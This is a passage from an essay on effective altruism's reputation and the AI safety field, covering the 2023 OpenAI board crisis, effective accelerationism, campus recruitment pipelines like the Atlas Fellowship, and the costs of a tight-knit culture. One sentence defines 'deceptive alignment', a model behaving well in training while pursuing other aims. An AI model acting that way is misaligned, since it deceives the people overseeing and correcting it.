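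The deposition's testimony about Anthropic fits the coup theory best. Sutskever said that on the weekend after the firing, the board talked to Dario and Daniela Amodei about a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. He remembered Toner as the director who most supported the merger but didn't know which side had proposed it. Marketing AI Institute reports that Toner publicly disputed his account. The talks ended almost at once and came after the vote, so they are poor evidence of why the directors voted as they did.

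OpenAI's lawyer used the same deposition to link Toner to Open Philanthropy, then to Holden Karnofsky, his wife Daniela Amodei, her brother Dario and Anthropic. Nearly a year later, the White House memo on effective altruism emphasized the same family connections.

Some of the damage to EA's reputation came from its own supporters. Jaan Tallinn told Semafor that the crisis showed the "fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them. *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024) reports that Toner and McCauley reached a similar conclusion in The Economist, where they wrote that events since they left boded ill for OpenAI's attempt to govern itself. OpenAI's new board replied that it also thought AI needed effective regulation.

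The OpenAI crisis gave investors a new objection to EA. Although FTX had already shown that a famous effective altruist could commit fraud, the crisis suggested that honest ones could put a huge investment at risk over a weekend. This is a worse problem for a start-up choosing its directors, because a background check won't reveal it.

### Effective accelerationism

By the time of the crisis, engineers and investors who disliked EA's caution had their own movement, effective accelerationism, usually written "e/acc". Its name combines "effective altruism" with "accelerationism", an older set of ideas about speeding up technological change. Its supporters want people to build technology, especially AI, with as few restrictions as possible. The earliest known reference to it is a May 2022 newsletter by four pseudonymous writers. In December 2023, Forbes revealed that one of them, who called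 himself Beff Jezos, was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who used to work on quantum computing at Google.

The founders of e/acc base their case on thermodynamics. Living things use energy and increase entropy, which is roughly disorder, so the founders think a civilisation that spreads through space and uses ever more energy is fulfilling the universe's purpose. This is a weak argument for building AI quickly, since a nuclear war would increase entropy too. The practical conclusions probably attracted more people than the physics. Supporters generally think the risk of extinction from AI is negligible, and that free markets and competition between many AI systems would deal with it better than governments could.

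The investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan both added "e/acc", short for "effective accelerationism", to their social media profiles in 2023. That October, a month before the OpenAI crisis, Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which several newspapers took as a statement of the movement's views. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* criticized Altman's return as "a resounding victory for 'effective accelerationists'". Most of the employees who threatened to quit had simpler reasons to want him back, such as their jobs and shares.

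Effective altruism (EA) and effective accelerationism (e/acc) have a lot in common. Both have members who care about the distant future of conscious life, and Émile Torres treats e/acc as an extension of the TESCREAL family of ideologies, which includes EA. Many effective altruists are also enthusiastic about new vaccines and want cities to build more housing. The movements disagree mainly about whether advanced AI might escape human control and whether anyone should slow it down in case it does.

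I suspect e/acc damaged EA's reputation among engineers mostly by turning a disagreement into a choice between two camps. Engineers who had simply found AI safety researchers too gloomy could now call themselves e/acc and call the researchers "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. People who had nothing to do with EA could also get these labels. Someone who asked for another week of testing before a release might sound like a decel, even if she was only worried about bugs.

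It's hard to tell how many minds e/acc changed. Some of its best-known supporters were investors who already had obvious reasons to oppose regulation, and critics have described it as a fringe movement. The joke in its name works only if readers have heard of effective altruism, and evidently many people in Silicon Valley had in May 2022, six months before FTX collapsed.

### How people get into AI safety

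The label's greatest effect may be on who joins the field. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, opens with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of her subject. She joins a campus group, reads books like Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and finds online forums about AI and the future of humanity. She takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the forums in her spare time. Eventually she realises that the community that shaped her main career decisions is also influencing companies, universities and governments.

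Ahmed and colleagues argue that overlapping groups interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine four places where this happens: forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Prize competitions can mix recruitment with research, because they pay newcomers to work on questions the sponsors already think are important, and the winners become known to people who are hiring.

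The study describes how the culture sustains itself but doesn't show what share of safety researchers came in this way. It appeared in a journal issue with a critical outlook. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, its introduction argues that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say within mainstream computer science.

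*Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, published in the University of Pennsylvania's 34th Street Magazine, describes students whose paths resemble the imaginary one. One of them, Evan Osgood, attended the Atlas Fellowship in Berkeley before his last year of high school and heard there that the world had only about 100 AI safety researchers. In 2022 the fellowship chose 100 teenagers from more than 4,000 applicants and offered scholarships of up to $50,000, with money from Open Philanthropy and Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. Osgood now studies prompt injection, a type of attack on language models that security engineers would recognise as a practical problem.

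Samuel Ratnam also attended Atlas. He became convinced about AI safety after Non-Trivial, another programme with the same main funder, and said its worksheets felt as if they "indoctrinate you into an ideology". He later helped run it and tried to persuade others. He now does alignment research and shares a house with others who work on AI safety.

### The empty EA club

When Hazem Hassan arrived at Penn, he joined the effective altruism club's Slack and found that "there was nobody" in it. By 2024 all the former organisers had graduated or taken leave to work on AI safety. He decided to restart the club.

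William MacAskill has said that AI safety groups are often displacing EA groups on campuses, which could happen in two ways. At Penn, the EA club persuaded its organisers that AI was the most important problem, and they left to work on it. Elsewhere, an AI safety group may recruit the same students before an EA group does. Nobody seems to have counted how many campuses fit each pattern.

If students increasingly learn about AI safety without encountering EA, the label should put fewer of them off. A student who dislikes moral philosophy, or who remembers Bankman-Fried, can join a reading group on how to test language models. But she may never compare AI with malaria or factory farming, the comparison that brought many older members into AI safety. It still persuades some people, such as Hassan, who had planned to become an entrepreneur and give away his income but began to consider a career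 in AI safety instead after learning about AI risk through EA.

The change worries some of the movement's older supporters. Brian Berkey, who teaches business ethics at Penn, read Peter Singer at 18 and lived mainly on cheap ramen for the rest of college to donate more. He accepts that extinction risks deserve more attention than they used to get, but he wants EA to be a broad progressive movement and fears it will attract only "a narrow circle" of people worried about AI.

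### Benefits and costs of a shared culture

A shared culture is very useful to a small field. Suppose a laboratory wants to hire someone to look for dangerous abilities in an unreleased model. It needs someone who won't leak what she finds, and may need her within a month. If three of its staff have argued with her online for years, they know how she thinks and how she behaves when she is wrong. They also share a vocabulary, so a researcher can say "deceptive alignment" and her colleague will know she means a model that behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, has stressed to MacAskill how much common intellectual ground helps safety researchers work together.

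The culture also supports people who do the right thing at their own expense. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he gave up a large part of his family's wealth so that he could speak freely. People at most workplaces would consider this foolish, and it is presumably easier among friends who admire it.

Working outside universities also helped the field. Transformer says that researchers worried about existential risk shed academia's baggage, but perhaps also some of its strengths. One such strength is criticism from strangers. A paper that circulates mainly among people with the same background may get quick, clever comments that don't question an assumption they all share.

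The OpenAI board illustrates how small these networks can be. Toner and McCauley also both sat on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, another EA-linked organisation. This is entirely proper, and a small field has few qualified people. But it means the two directors have one network to ask for advice instead of two, and it gives critics another connection to point to. Semafor's reporter, after months of studying AI safety, complained that the field's EA-linked groups had little contact with civil society groups concerned about bias and privacy. They also rarely drew on existing expertise in biosecurity, though many of them worried about AI-assisted bioterrorism.

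Dependence on a few funders makes this worse. A young researcher may hesitate to publish a paper arguing that Coefficient Giving's main research programmes are a mistake, even if nobody threatens her, because she worries about who will fund her next project.

I think AI safety employers gain less from shared membership in effective altruism than they did when the field was small. When perhaps 100 people worked on AI safety, hiring through friends was often the only practical option. Training programmes now receive so many applications that employers can judge strangers by their work. Shared membership has probably also become more harmful, because governments now listen to the field's advice and opponents study its social ties.

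### The people who left

Crystal Lin was co-president of the EA club at the University of Toronto. The Centre for Effective Altruism gave the club grants and put her in touch with mentors, whom she found "proselytize-y". She thought EA was intellectually interesting but resigned, saying, "I didn't enjoy how instrumental I felt."

Another student, whom 34th Street Magazine calls Alice, attended the Atlas Fellowship. On the last night, an instructor took her away from the party to debate whether biology explains why men do better in EA circles. He set a timer and told her she could leave when it went off. She was crying by the time it did. Two other men had challenged her views during the programme. Afterwards she limited her contact with the EA community, and she now leads advocacy work for minority students. Berkey told the magazine that EA had often failed to condemn bad behaviour but that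 the problem was not unique to EA.

Lin left because she disliked being used for recruitment, and Alice left because she disliked how people treated her. Neither left because of the name, so an AI safety programme with the same staff and habits would probably have lost them both too.

Two cases can't show how common this is. Surveys of people in the field can't either, because they miss everyone who left early or never joined. The EA Survey has the same gap, since few people who want nothing to do with the movement will answer it. Suppose a survey of 200 AI safety researchers finds that 120 entered the field through EA and only 10 ever minded the label. The survey would produce the same result whether the label had driven away 20 other people or 2,000. It also wouldn't show how many of the 120 would have found AI safety without EA.

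A better study would start with people who have not yet decided. A training programme could advertise to several thousand computer science students, mention its EA funding in a random half of the adverts, and compare the number and quality of applicants from each half. To be fair to applicants who weren't told about the funding, the programme should tell them before they accept a place, and count how many then drop out.
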